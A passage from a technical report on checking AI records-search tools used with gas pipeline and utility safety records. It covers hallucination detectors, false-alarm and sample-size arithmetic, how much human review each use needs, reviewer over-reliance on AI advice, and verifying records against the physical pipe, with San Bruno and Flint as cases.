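The stronger model caught nearly every error, but on the larger set a third of its flags were wrong. The results on the smaller set are more independent, because the researchers used an AI model to choose which labels in the larger set needed review. The new labels may therefore favor the kinds of error that AI checkers find easily.

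Much of the benefit came from simply asking a model to check the answer. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini caught 63.0% of the unfaithful answers in the smaller set, compared with 71.8% for the full procedure. Splitting the answer into claims helped more with locating the error, raising the F1 score from 8.1% to 40.4%. That score is still low, partly because RT4CHART tends to mark a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong.

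Checking an answer with GPT-4o mini cost about one cent, so an operator could afford to check every answer its tool gives. Three runs on the same answers produced similar scores.

RT4CHART has several weaknesses that matter for old engineering records. It correctly labeled only 40.9% of the answers that contradicted their sources. It may have flagged some of the others as unsupported, but an engineer needs to know the difference, because a contradiction means that the records contain different information. It can also miss a change in certainty, such as when "the crew may have tested the pipe" becomes "the crew tested the pipe" in the answer. It sometimes flags faithful answers when the documents repeat or contradict one another, as PG&E's did. Its tests used general English text, with no drawings or work orders.

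### Counting the false alarms

A detector that performs well on a benchmark can produce mostly false alarms in daily use. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are unfaithful. A detector catches 80% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones:

- real errors flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- faithful answers flagged: 0.10 × 980 = 98
- total flags: 16 + 98 = 114
- errors missed: 20 − 16 = 4

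Only 14% of the flagged answers are actually unfaithful, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss flags without reading them. The detector still saves work, because at five minutes each, checking the 114 flagged answers takes 9.5 hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 83. If the reviewers recognize all 16 flagged errors, which is optimistic, the share of unfaithful answers falls from 2% to 0.4%.

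Benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of bad answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one set with 510 unfaithful answers and 479 faithful ones. The same detector would raise about 456 flags on that set, 89% of them correct. Operators should therefore ask vendors what share of bad answers the detector catches and what share of good answers it wrongly flags, then use their own error rate to calculate the number of false alarms.

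The detector in this example is fairly good. It correctly classifies 80% of unfaithful answers and 90% of faithful ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 85%. Guessing would give 50%. Xiong and colleagues compared about 20 detectors on answers from Llama 2, a model released in 2023. The best was their own RAGLens, which looks for signs of hallucination in the model's internal activity. It scored between 76% and 83% on the four tests. Newer detectors may do better, but an operator would need to see results on technical records before assuming so.

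Long answers also produce more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a faithful answer of five claims about 10% of the time and one of 20 claims about 33% of the time:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Some detectors have a setting that reduces false alarms. Hu and colleagues' detector flags an answer only if the share of suspicious parts exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 20%, an answer with one bad part out of ten would pass. That might be acceptable for a summary of a news article, but not for a summary of safety records, where the bad part could be a wall thickness. For these records, the threshold should be zero, and the operator can limit false alarms by asking for shorter answers.

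### How many test answers are enough

Before putting a tool into use, an operator may want evidence that no more than a certain share of its answers are unfaithful. The arithmetic is the same as for an elusion test. To support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the chance of seeing no errors must be no higher than 5% when 1% of all answers are unfaithful:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The operator therefore needs 299 test answers with no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Checking 3,000 answers by hand would take 500 hours at ten minutes each, so an operator might reserve the 0.1% limit for questions where a wrong answer could be dangerous, such as those about pressure limits.

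The operator can plan a test that allows for errors, but it needs more answers. To support the 1% limit, the test needs 473 answers if one error is allowed and 628 if two are. The operator has to choose the number of answers in advance. If it starts with 299 and adds more each time it finds an error, it will eventually pass some tools that should fail.

A 1% limit may also be less strict than it sounds, because a tool that gives 1,000 answers a week could meet it and still give about ten unfaithful ones.

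The calculation assumes the test questions are a random sample of the questions engineers will ask. Results from 299 questions about clean, typed documents are little evidence of how the tool will perform on faded microfiche. Asking 299 versions of one question about one drawing would not be enough either, because the answers would tend to be right or wrong together. It is safer to sample from real queries and to run separate tests for the types of question that matter most.

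It also assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 80%, then 299 answers with no detected errors support a limit of 1.25%. At RT4CHART's catch rate of 71.8%, the limit would be about 1.4%, and at HHEM's 26.9%, about 3.7%. A vendor that reports a test with no detected errors should therefore say who or what checked the answers, and how many planted errors the same checker caught.

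### A test question from Line 132

The two pressure limits that PG&E recorded for Line 132 make a good test, because a tool can easily give an answer that is supported but incomplete. A tester could ask, "What pressure limits did PG&E record for Line 132 at mile post 39.1, when did they change, and why?" Mile post 39.1 is in the segment that ruptured, which runs from mile post 39.04 to 39.37, according to Felts.

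The tester supplies the 1965 company document, the August 1978 letter with its list of corrected limits, both versions of the handwritten log, and PG&E's later explanation, but leaves out Felts's testimony because it discusses the conflict and would make the question too easy.

A passing answer would say roughly that PG&E listed a limit of 400 psi in 1965. In an August 1978 letter, it lowered the limit to 390 psi between mile posts 35.84 and 46.59, and a note dated 10 December 2003 changed it back to 400 psi. The letter and the note cite different pressure readings from 1968. PG&E later called the lower figure a mistake, but the records supplied don't give the reason for the difference.

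The answers below should fail.

| Answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The limit is 400 psi." | It has a source but leaves out the 390 psi limit, which PG&E's records showed for 25 years |
| "PG&E corrected a clerical error in 2003." | It presents the company's explanation as an established fact |
| "PG&E lowered the limit because of doubts about the welds." | None of the documents gives this reason |
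| "The records conflict." | It is true, but it gives no values or dates |

The question is hard for automated checkers too. One document supports the claim "the limit was 400 psi" and another contradicts it, so RT4CHART would provisionally mark the claim as contradicted. The claim "the August 1978 letter lists 390 psi for mile posts 35.84 to 46.59" avoids this problem because only the letter can confirm or refute it. Operators should instruct a tool to give the document and date for every value, which makes its answers easier for both people and automated checkers to verify.

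The tester can check other abilities by slightly changing the question or the records. One version can ask about mile post 20, where the 1978 letter doesn't apply and PG&E kept the limit at 400 psi. But Felts describes a 2003 revision of the official list that shows the whole line at 390 psi. If the tester includes that revision, a passing answer has to mention the disagreement. The tester can also remove the 1978 letter and check that the tool doesn't invent a basis for the lower limit. The tester should run each version several times, because the tool can give different answers to the same question.

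### Faithful answers from false records

PG&E's first statement to the NTSB, that the pipe was seamless, would have passed most of these tests because it matched the company's GIS. An AI tool could have quoted "seamless" exactly from the GIS, and Constrained Hybrid Decoding would have allowed it. RT4CHART would probably have marked the claim as supported, and the as-built drawings could have provided a second citation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can miss an error when incorrect documents consistently support it.

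A model might even have failed a faithfulness test by answering correctly. The NTSB found that no US manufacturer qualified by the American Petroleum Institute made 30-inch seamless pipe when the line was built. If a model had answered on that basis that the pipe probably had a seam, a checker would have marked the claim as contradicted by the records.

When an entry looks wrong, a tool can report it as written and add a separate warning, such as "This entry may be wrong, because 30-inch pipe normally has a seam." Operators shouldn't let tools overrule the records, because a model's general knowledge is often wrong about a particular pipe. The tester should score these warnings separately from the answer.

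## Deciding how much human review each use needs

Automated faithfulness checks miss some errors and can't detect when a record itself is false, so people still have to review a tool's answers. Reviewing every answer with the same care would use up much of the time the tool saves. An operator can instead match the amount of review to the use, since a wrong wall thickness does far less harm in background reading than in a pressure calculation.

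### Ranking uses by consequence

The ranking depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether a later step would catch it first. The rules on safety records don't set review levels for AI answers, so the table below is a proposal.

| Use | If the answer is wrong | Later step that might catch it | Review | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding background reading | An engineer loses time or reads the wrong report | The engineer reads the documents before relying on them | The user opens the page behind any fact they repeat, and the operator spot-checks a sample | The user |
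| Preparing a work package | A crew works on the wrong equipment or misses a hazard | Other departments review the package, but may see only what it contains | A second engineer checks each AI-supplied fact against its source and separately lists the equipment affected | The responsible engineer and every department whose equipment the work affects |
| Setting a pressure limit | A line may run at an unsafe pressure for decades | Possibly none before a pressure test or a failure | Independent verification of every input, with a separate search for later changes | An engineer with authority to set limits who did not prepare the answer |
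| Telling a digging crew where a pipe lies | The crew may hit the pipe within minutes | Only finding the pipe on site | The answer is a starting point, and someone locates the pipe before a machine digs | A qualified locator on site, and anyone in the crew may stop the work |

A later step offers little protection against an error in a record if it relies on that same record. At Quecreek, drilling ahead might have shown that the map was wrong, but the engineers used that map to decide whether the rule on drilling ahead applied.

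The same answer can also need more review later if someone puts it to a different use. For example, an engineer might copy a thickness from background notes into a work package months later. The notes should therefore mark the value as unverified, and anyone who reuses it should do the review that the new use requires.

Academic peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested a similar division for checking references. They would leave less important citations to AI and personally check those critical to a paper's argument.

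Naming an approver does not ensure an effective review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI programming tools, warns that a human reviewer may see too little of the work, see it too late, have no practical way to check it or lack the authority to stop it. At Merrimack Valley, the department that knew about sensing lines didn't have to sign the project's review form. An operator should check each approver in the table for all four problems before the tool goes into use.

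### How many wrong answers get past reviewers

Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones:

- wrong answers: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200
- caught: 0.70 × 200 = 140
- missed: 200 − 140 = 60

Review cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.6%, but 60 wrong answers still get through. This result depends heavily on reviewers catching 70% of errors, and experiments have found very different catch rates.

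*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, is the closest experiment to a records search. The researchers asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 had the full article, another had the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest, and the third had an explanation written by an AI model.

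The researchers published each group's accuracy and how often it accepted the answers. These figures give the approximate share of wrong answers each group caught and of correct answers it rejected. The last column applies the catch rates to the 200 wrong answers in the example.

| What reviewers saw | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Missed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
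| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 52 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 38 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 40% | 2% | 120 |

The three groups had similar overall accuracy, from 81% to 86%, and were about equally confident. An operator that measured only accuracy or confidence would have missed the problem with the explanations. Over 10,000 answers, reading explanations instead of passages would save about 21 hours but let through 82 more wrong answers.

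Wrong AI suggestions can make even trained professionals less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

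Reviewers may also skip some of the checking. In a survey of clinicians who use generative AI, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that they verified 70% of its output on average, and that those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The share of errors caught may be lower, because reviewers can miss errors in what they check. If engineers checked 70% of answers and caught 74% of the errors in those, they would catch only 52% of all errors. The clinicians may have chosen the riskiest passages to check, which would be less worrying, but the survey couldn't show whether they did.

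Reviewers may also check a tool's output less carefully the longer they use it. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time examining the results, according to Defense One (2026). An operator that tests its reviewers only when it introduces a tool could miss this decline.

### Citations, explanations and confidence scores

Citations help most when the reviewer can see the cited text. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the passages appeared beside the answer, so checking took one click. With only a document number, the reviewer has to find the page, and people check less when checking is harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

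When answers combined several facts, people given the full article were somewhat more accurate than people given passages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Written explanations have a poor record of helping people catch AI errors. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, participants were told that a different AI would explain whether each answer was correct, but the model was actually told to justify the answer. A model asked to look for errors might have helped more. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its misleading answers. According to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a line on a drawing can do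 this, but a fluent paragraph about why 0.375 inch is plausible gives the engineer nothing to check.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated these kinds of help in a larger set of experiments. Paid online workers judged whether AI-written sentences from a test set of 1,918 were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict on each sentence. Different groups of workers saw different parts of the assistant's work, and the groups averaged about 72 people.

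On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least certain, showing workers only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This material helped when the assistant's verdict, which these workers did not see, was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Workers who saw the verdict with either a confidence score or the assistant's reasoning did worse than unaided workers on the sentences the assistant had got wrong.

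The confidence score was fairly accurate, so bad scores alone don't explain this result. Jain and colleagues found the score more useful for deciding which sentences a person should review. An operator could likewise send low-confidence answers to a reviewer without showing them the score.

By a later round, practice had raised unaided workers' accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. Showing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made workers less accurate overall. An operator should therefore retest its review screen after engineers have used it for a few months.

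### Time pressure

Time pressure may make mistakes bigger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing the advice. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had to discard some data and relied on simple averages, so the result is tentative.

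The 7% is also not a miss rate, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. Other research points to a stronger effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which concluded that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about at once. An engineer handling a gas leak at night would be in that position. For urgent work, it is safer to verify the likely answers in advance, such as the valve list for each line.

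### How far the results transfer to engineers

None of these experiments involved engineers checking old records, but there is reason to expect engineers to do better than the online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing over-reliance used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Over-reliance was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. The mammogram experiment is an important exception, because the radiologists were doing a familiar task and still over-relied.

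How well people catch AI errors also depends on the task. Checking a wall thickness against the page it is printed on is easier than interpreting a mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm. Engineers may therefore catch a misquoted thickness but miss a doubtful diagnosis of a pump failure.

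Omissions are also hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, explains that a reviewer has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is on the page.

Errors were also much more common in these experiments than in the example above, where one answer in 50 is wrong. About 30% of the answers were wrong in Irons and colleagues' experiment, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment. Reviewers who rarely find errors may stop looking closely, so catch rates from these experiments could overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch with a more accurate tool.

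An operator can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by adding known wrong answers to their queue. If they catch 70 of 100, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 60% to 78%, so between 44 and 80 of the 200 wrong answers would get through. The planted answers should include omissions as well as wrong numbers, and the operator must remove every one of them before anyone can act on it.

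### Independent verification

In independent verification, a second person answers the question from the source documents without seeing the AI's answer. Reading and approving the AI's answer is quicker, but it shapes what the reviewer looks for.

In the segment 114 example, a reviewer who receives "0.375 inch, 1956 drawing" opens the drawing, finds 0.375 and approves the answer. An engineer doing independent verification receives only the question, "What is the wall thickness along segment 114?" She searches the job files and work orders and writes down each value with its document and page before comparing her list with the AI's answer. If she has found the 1988 work order, her list will differ from the AI's answer.

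The reviewer has to do her own search. If she works only from the documents the AI tool retrieved, she can catch a misread number but will miss any work order the tool failed to retrieve. Ideally, she would use a different search method, such as going through the job file in order.

When the reviewer's answer differs from the AI's, someone should go back to the documents instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice. They then switched to the AI's side of the decision threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, according to research cited by Jain and colleagues, but people can still give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

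Suppose that the second engineer gets 5% of answers wrong and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The chance that both are wrong is:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

That is ten answers in 10,000, compared with 60 when the engineer reads and approves the AI's answers. The number may be lower, because if the AI and the engineer gave different wrong answers, the mismatch would still reveal a problem. However, they would disagree on about 680 answers, most of them because of the engineer's own mistakes, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

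In practice, people's mistakes are often related. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated and the sentences equally hard, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual figure, with an average of 5.5 votes per sentence, was 80.6%. Many people got the same difficult sentences wrong, and a faint drawing could mislead both an engineer and an AI tool in the same way. Independent verification also doesn't help when the source itself is false, as with San Bruno's "seamless" pipe.

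### Setting review time against search time

Suppose a search by the old method takes 30 minutes, the AI tool takes one minute, reading and approving takes five, and settling a disagreement takes 15. These times are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with its own. The table compares the hours needed for 10,000 questions.

| Method | Hours | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Old search, no AI | 5,000 | Unknown |
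| AI with no review | 170 | 200 |
| AI with reading and approving | 1,000 | 60 |
| AI with independent verification of every answer | 5,340 | 10 |
| AI with independent verification of 500 high-consequence answers, and reading and approving for the rest | 1,220 | 58 |

Independently verifying every answer takes longer than the old method, so no operator is likely to keep it up. Verifying only the 500 answers that matter most adds just 220 hours or so to the time spent reading and approving. The total number of wrong answers barely changes, but the expected number among those 500 falls from three to 0.5. This is the main practical reason to rank uses by consequence.

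The hours for reading and approving don't include follow-up on rejected answers. Reviewers might catch the 140 wrong answers but also reject 9% of the correct ones, the full-article group's rate in Irons and colleagues' experiment. If each rejection led to a 30-minute search, follow-up would add about 510 hours, and the tool would still save about 3,500 of the original 5,000 hours.

Reviewing longer documents uses up more of the time an AI tool saves. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note of a patient visit. An engineer reviewing a 30-page work package could need hours. An operator should therefore add the review time for its own mix of uses to any search time a vendor quotes.

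### A false report about a ship's cargo

Review can also come too late to prevent wasted or dangerous work. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a document that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The document stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

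Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes what CNN's sources said happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified signals intelligence but got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

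The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the military did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, an ordinary check against the source material worked, and someone could have done it before the report went out. The standard format apparently made the report look like any other intelligence product. An AI-drafted work package would look just as familiar to a maintenance crew. The operator should therefore require the source check before issuing the package, and the package should show who did the check and which statements came from AI.

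### The case for lighter review

People also miss things without AI, so it's unfair to compare an AI tool with a perfect search. Junior lawyers in the opioid litigation test overlooked about a third of the relevant documents, and several people at Columbia Gas knew about the sensing lines but didn't get them into the work package. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated medical records, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases. In one of those cases, the clinician's summary left out something significant. Raters also found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries, so the result supports using AI drafts more than leaving them unchecked.

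The strongest evidence for reviewing less comes from Jain and colleagues. Their AI tool judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, better than the average worker or a majority vote, so replacing its verdicts with the workers' would have made the results worse. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged only the 280 sentences with the lowest AI confidence, about 15% of the total, and to 91.3% when those people could see the assistant's search results and quotations.

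Routing by confidence would suit a question with a single printed answer, such as the wall thickness on one drawing, but it is less convincing for an archive search. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their model 50 times and counting how often the verdicts agreed. A records tool that searched the same incomplete index 50 times could give the same incomplete answer every time and get a high confidence score. Even at 91.3% accuracy, about 167 of the 1,918 sentences had the wrong verdict.

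Evidence from medicine favors keeping some review. In the trial reported by *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught them, and made fewer errors overall in assessments with its help. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers did better than the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions, perhaps because a garbled word is easier to spot than a plausible wrong rating.

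Lighter review is reasonable for background reading, because a person will read the documents anyway. It could also be reasonable for work packages on low-risk equipment, if the AI tool misses fewer records than the operator's old search method when both are tested on the same questions. Decisions about pressure limits and digging need closer review even if the tool performs better than the old method, because it will still make errors that later steps may not catch. These decisions are few enough for an operator to manage the extra work.

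### New York's inquiry into AI at utilities

Regulators have little information about how utilities review AI output. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began to collect some by ordering electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies and procedures for it. The inventory is the first step in an inquiry, although a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls the effort an audit. The commission plans to assess the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include hallucinations and misconfiguration, which it said could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure.

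New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and identify the kind of model, such as generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to strengthen its "inspection and mapping capabilities", so its reports may cover some infrastructure records.

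The first inventories were due around 16 November, but the commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December. Neither news report mentions a requirement to disclose how often the tools are wrong or how often reviewers catch the errors. Without those two figures, the commission could confirm that a utility has a review procedure but could not tell whether it works.

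## Checking the records against the physical asset

Even a reviewer who finds every relevant document can't detect an error that all of them share. The records listed the San Bruno pipe as "seamless", which was wrong. More searching could only have found more copies of that mistake, and someone had to look at the pipe to learn what kind it was.

An operator should measure instead of searching further when:

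- every document that gives a value traces back to one unconfirmed source
- the documents show what someone planned to install, not what the crew installed
- the value could have changed since the last inspection, like the position of a valve or the thickness of a corroding wall
- a search of every known collection has found no source document.

Measurements have errors too, so the operator needs to know how much of the asset a test covers and how often it gives a wrong result.

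### Testing the steel in old gas pipelines

Section 192.607 of the US pipeline regulations explains how to replace missing records of a gas transmission line with measurements. It applies when another section requires it, for example when an operator must reconfirm a pressure limit but lacks traceable, verifiable and complete records of the pipe's diameter, wall thickness, seam type or grade. eCFR's *Verification of Pipeline Material Properties and Attributes* gives the text as of August 2026.

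The operator tests buried pipe when it exposes the pipe for certain other reasons, such as a repair or the examination of a possible defect, so it doesn't have to dig holes just for testing. PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2019) calls this approach "opportunistic".

The tests can be destructive or nondestructive. For a destructive test, the operator removes a cylinder of pipe and has its strength measured directly. For a nondestructive test, the operator leaves the pipe in place and estimates its strength from at least ten readings at each location, spread over at least two quarters of the circumference. An expert must have validated the nondestructive method against destructive tests on steel of similar grade and age, and the operator has to allow for measurement error.

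An operator can also test a sample instead of every segment. It groups segments into a population with the same nominal wall thickness, grade and manufacturing process, and dates no more than two years apart. It then tests at each qualifying excavation until it has done one test per mile, up to 150. If all 150 tests agreed with the records and the sites were random, the operator could be 95% confident that less than about 2% of the population differed from the records. A 40-mile population needs only 40 tests, so under the same conditions the limit would be about 7% instead of 2%.

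The real assurance is weaker because operators dig where they have repairs to make or defects to examine, not at random sites. They also define the populations using records that may be wrong. Segment 180's badly welded pups would have been in the same population as the pipe around them, because PG&E's records didn't show the difference.

Short pieces are especially easy to miss. If segment 114 were a mile long and a dig exposed 10 feet of it, the chance that a randomly placed dig would reveal any of the 40 feet replaced in 1988 would be:

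(40 + 10) ÷ 5,280 ≈ 0.01

When a test contradicts the records, the operator must notify PHMSA and expand the sampling until it has at least 95% confidence that the properties it uses are valid. This requirement is looser than it sounds, because the rule doesn't specify what share of the pipe may differ from the records. If no tests contradict the records, 59 random tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the pipe differs, but lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 tests. The operator should state its chosen limit in the notification.

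When tests find stronger steel than the records show, the rule lets the operator use the results to raise the pipe's grade only if the original grade is unknown and the pressure limit relies on the default strength of 24,000 psi.

### What each way of reconfirming a pressure limit can show

Some of the six methods for reconfirming a pressure limit under section 192.624 don't involve examining the pipe. The limitations in the last column are inferences from how each method works.

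| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure test | The pipe held the test pressure on that day, including any weak seams | The wall thickness or grade, or how fast a surviving flaw will grow |
| Pressure reduction | The new limit is well below a pressure the line recently sustained | Whether the pipe has serious flaws |
| Engineering critical assessment | Whether known or assumed flaws could make the pipe fail | The effect of flaws that inspection missed and the analysis didn't allow for |
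| Pipe replacement | What is now in the ground, if the crew documents it | The condition of the old pipe on either side |
| Smaller reduction with patrols and leak surveys | Leaks, and some margin below past pressure | Flaws that haven't leaked |
| Other technology | Whatever the operator can demonstrate that it detects | Flaws too small for it to detect |

In the first method, the operator divides the test pressure by 1.25, or by a larger factor in some locations. A line must therefore hold at least 500 psi in the test to qualify for a limit of 400 psi. The operator must also check its material records and fill any gaps under section 192.607, because the test alone doesn't reveal the pipe's properties.

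Pressure reduction also depends on records. Under the eCFR text, the line must have sustained the earlier pressure for a total of at least eight hours within 30 days, and the operator must account for pressure loss along the line. An AI tool that picked the highest number in a pressure log could miss both conditions.

The smaller reduction divides the past pressure by only 1.1 and is available only where the potential impact radius, an estimate of how far a rupture could cause serious harm, is 150 feet or less. An operator that proposes another technology has to tell PHMSA the probability that the technology will detect a flaw. This requirement is a good model for buying an AI search tool, where the equivalent figure is recall, the share of relevant records the tool finds.

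PHMSA's *Removing Unnecessary Provision for Material Properties Verification During MAOP Reconfirmation* (2026) would change the pressure test method so that operators no longer have to test the material of pipe cut out to attach test equipment. It would also delete the explicit requirement to test pipe that fails, on the grounds that other rules already require operators to investigate failures. The industry associations INGAA and GPA Midstream (2026) supported the proposal as removing "an unnecessary compliance step". PHMSA's experts estimate that a material test takes an engineer about eight hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend checking a record, even one nobody has reason to doubt, when the pipe is already out of the ground.

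### Flint's records and the pipes under its streets

Flint, Michigan, had to find thousands of lead pipes using records that were often wrong. In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River without proper corrosion control. Lead then leached from the service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main.

The city had more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in a basement, along with annotated maps. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the digitized records listed 25,974 properties with copper lines, 4,376 with lead, about 13,000 with galvanized steel or other materials, and 13,179 with unknown materials. Some entries read "Copper/Lead" with no indication of which part of the line was which.

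*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that by late September 2016, crews digging at 171 homes had found lead in the public part of the line at 165 of them (96%), although the records indicated lead at only 40% of those homes. In a larger comparison, the records listed copper at 1,489 homes, but inspectors found copper on both the public and private sides at only 1,115 of them (75%). Of 84 homes listed as lead, 24 had copper on both sides. Officials had mostly chosen homes where they expected lead, so these error rates don't apply to the whole city.

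The researchers built a model that estimated each home's probability of having a hazardous line, meaning one with lead or galvanized steel. They trained it on homes that crews had already inspected, using the old records and features such as each home's age, value and location. A second step adjusted the estimates by voting precinct, moving those for precincts with few inspections toward the city average.

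The model also needed data from ordinary homes, or it would have predicted too much lead. The researchers therefore selected homes for inspection by hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with water and vacuums it up. This cost as little as $250 per home, compared with $2,500 to $5,000 for a full excavation. The hydrovac couldn't dig through pavement, and 20% to 25% of attempts failed.

On 1,606 homes held back from training, the model was right 91.6% of the time. The paper's published error rates conflict, however. Its introduction gives a true positive rate of 97%, but its results section gives a false-negative rate of 27%, which would mean a true positive rate of 73%. The results section also gives a false-positive rate of 3%, and its two rates are probably the wrong way round. In the comparison with the city's records, about 77.7% of homes had something other than copper on both sides. If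 the model caught 97% of hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones, the results would be:

share of homes flagged = 0.97 × 0.777 + 0.27 × 0.223 ≈ 0.81

accuracy = 0.97 × 0.777 + 0.73 × 0.223 ≈ 0.92

Both match the published figures. On this reading, the model missed few hazardous lines but would have sent crews to many safe ones.

The researchers also estimated that their method could have cut the rate of unnecessary replacement visits from 18.8% to 2.0%. The estimate comes from a simulation on homes that crews had already visited, most of which had hazardous lines, not from fieldwork in Flint.

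Other evidence on prediction in Flint is mixed. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) summarizes a test of a different model against 26,750 excavations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that model scored 0.9 for copper and for galvanized steel but only 0.6 for lead. A revised version scored 0.8 for lead.

### What happened when Flint stopped following the model

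At the end of 2017, Flint hired the engineering firm AECOM to run the program. AECOM discarded the model's predictions, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, sent the project manager five emails and got no reply. The manager said AECOM had only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered a database with a score for every address. Mayor Karen Weaver also told AECOM to work in every ward and dig at every house on selected blocks.

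The share of digs that found hazardous lines fell sharply.

| Period and area | Homes checked | Hazardous lines found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, through 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| Whole city, 2018 to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

Even the 2017 hit rate depends on what counts as a dig. City of Flint's *Mayor Weaver Responds to Motion Filed Against City in Federal Court* lists 1,439 homes where crews found copper and had nothing to replace. Combined with the 6,228 replacements, that gives a hit rate of 81%. This rate excludes another 4,656 hydrovac checks, which the city counted separately.

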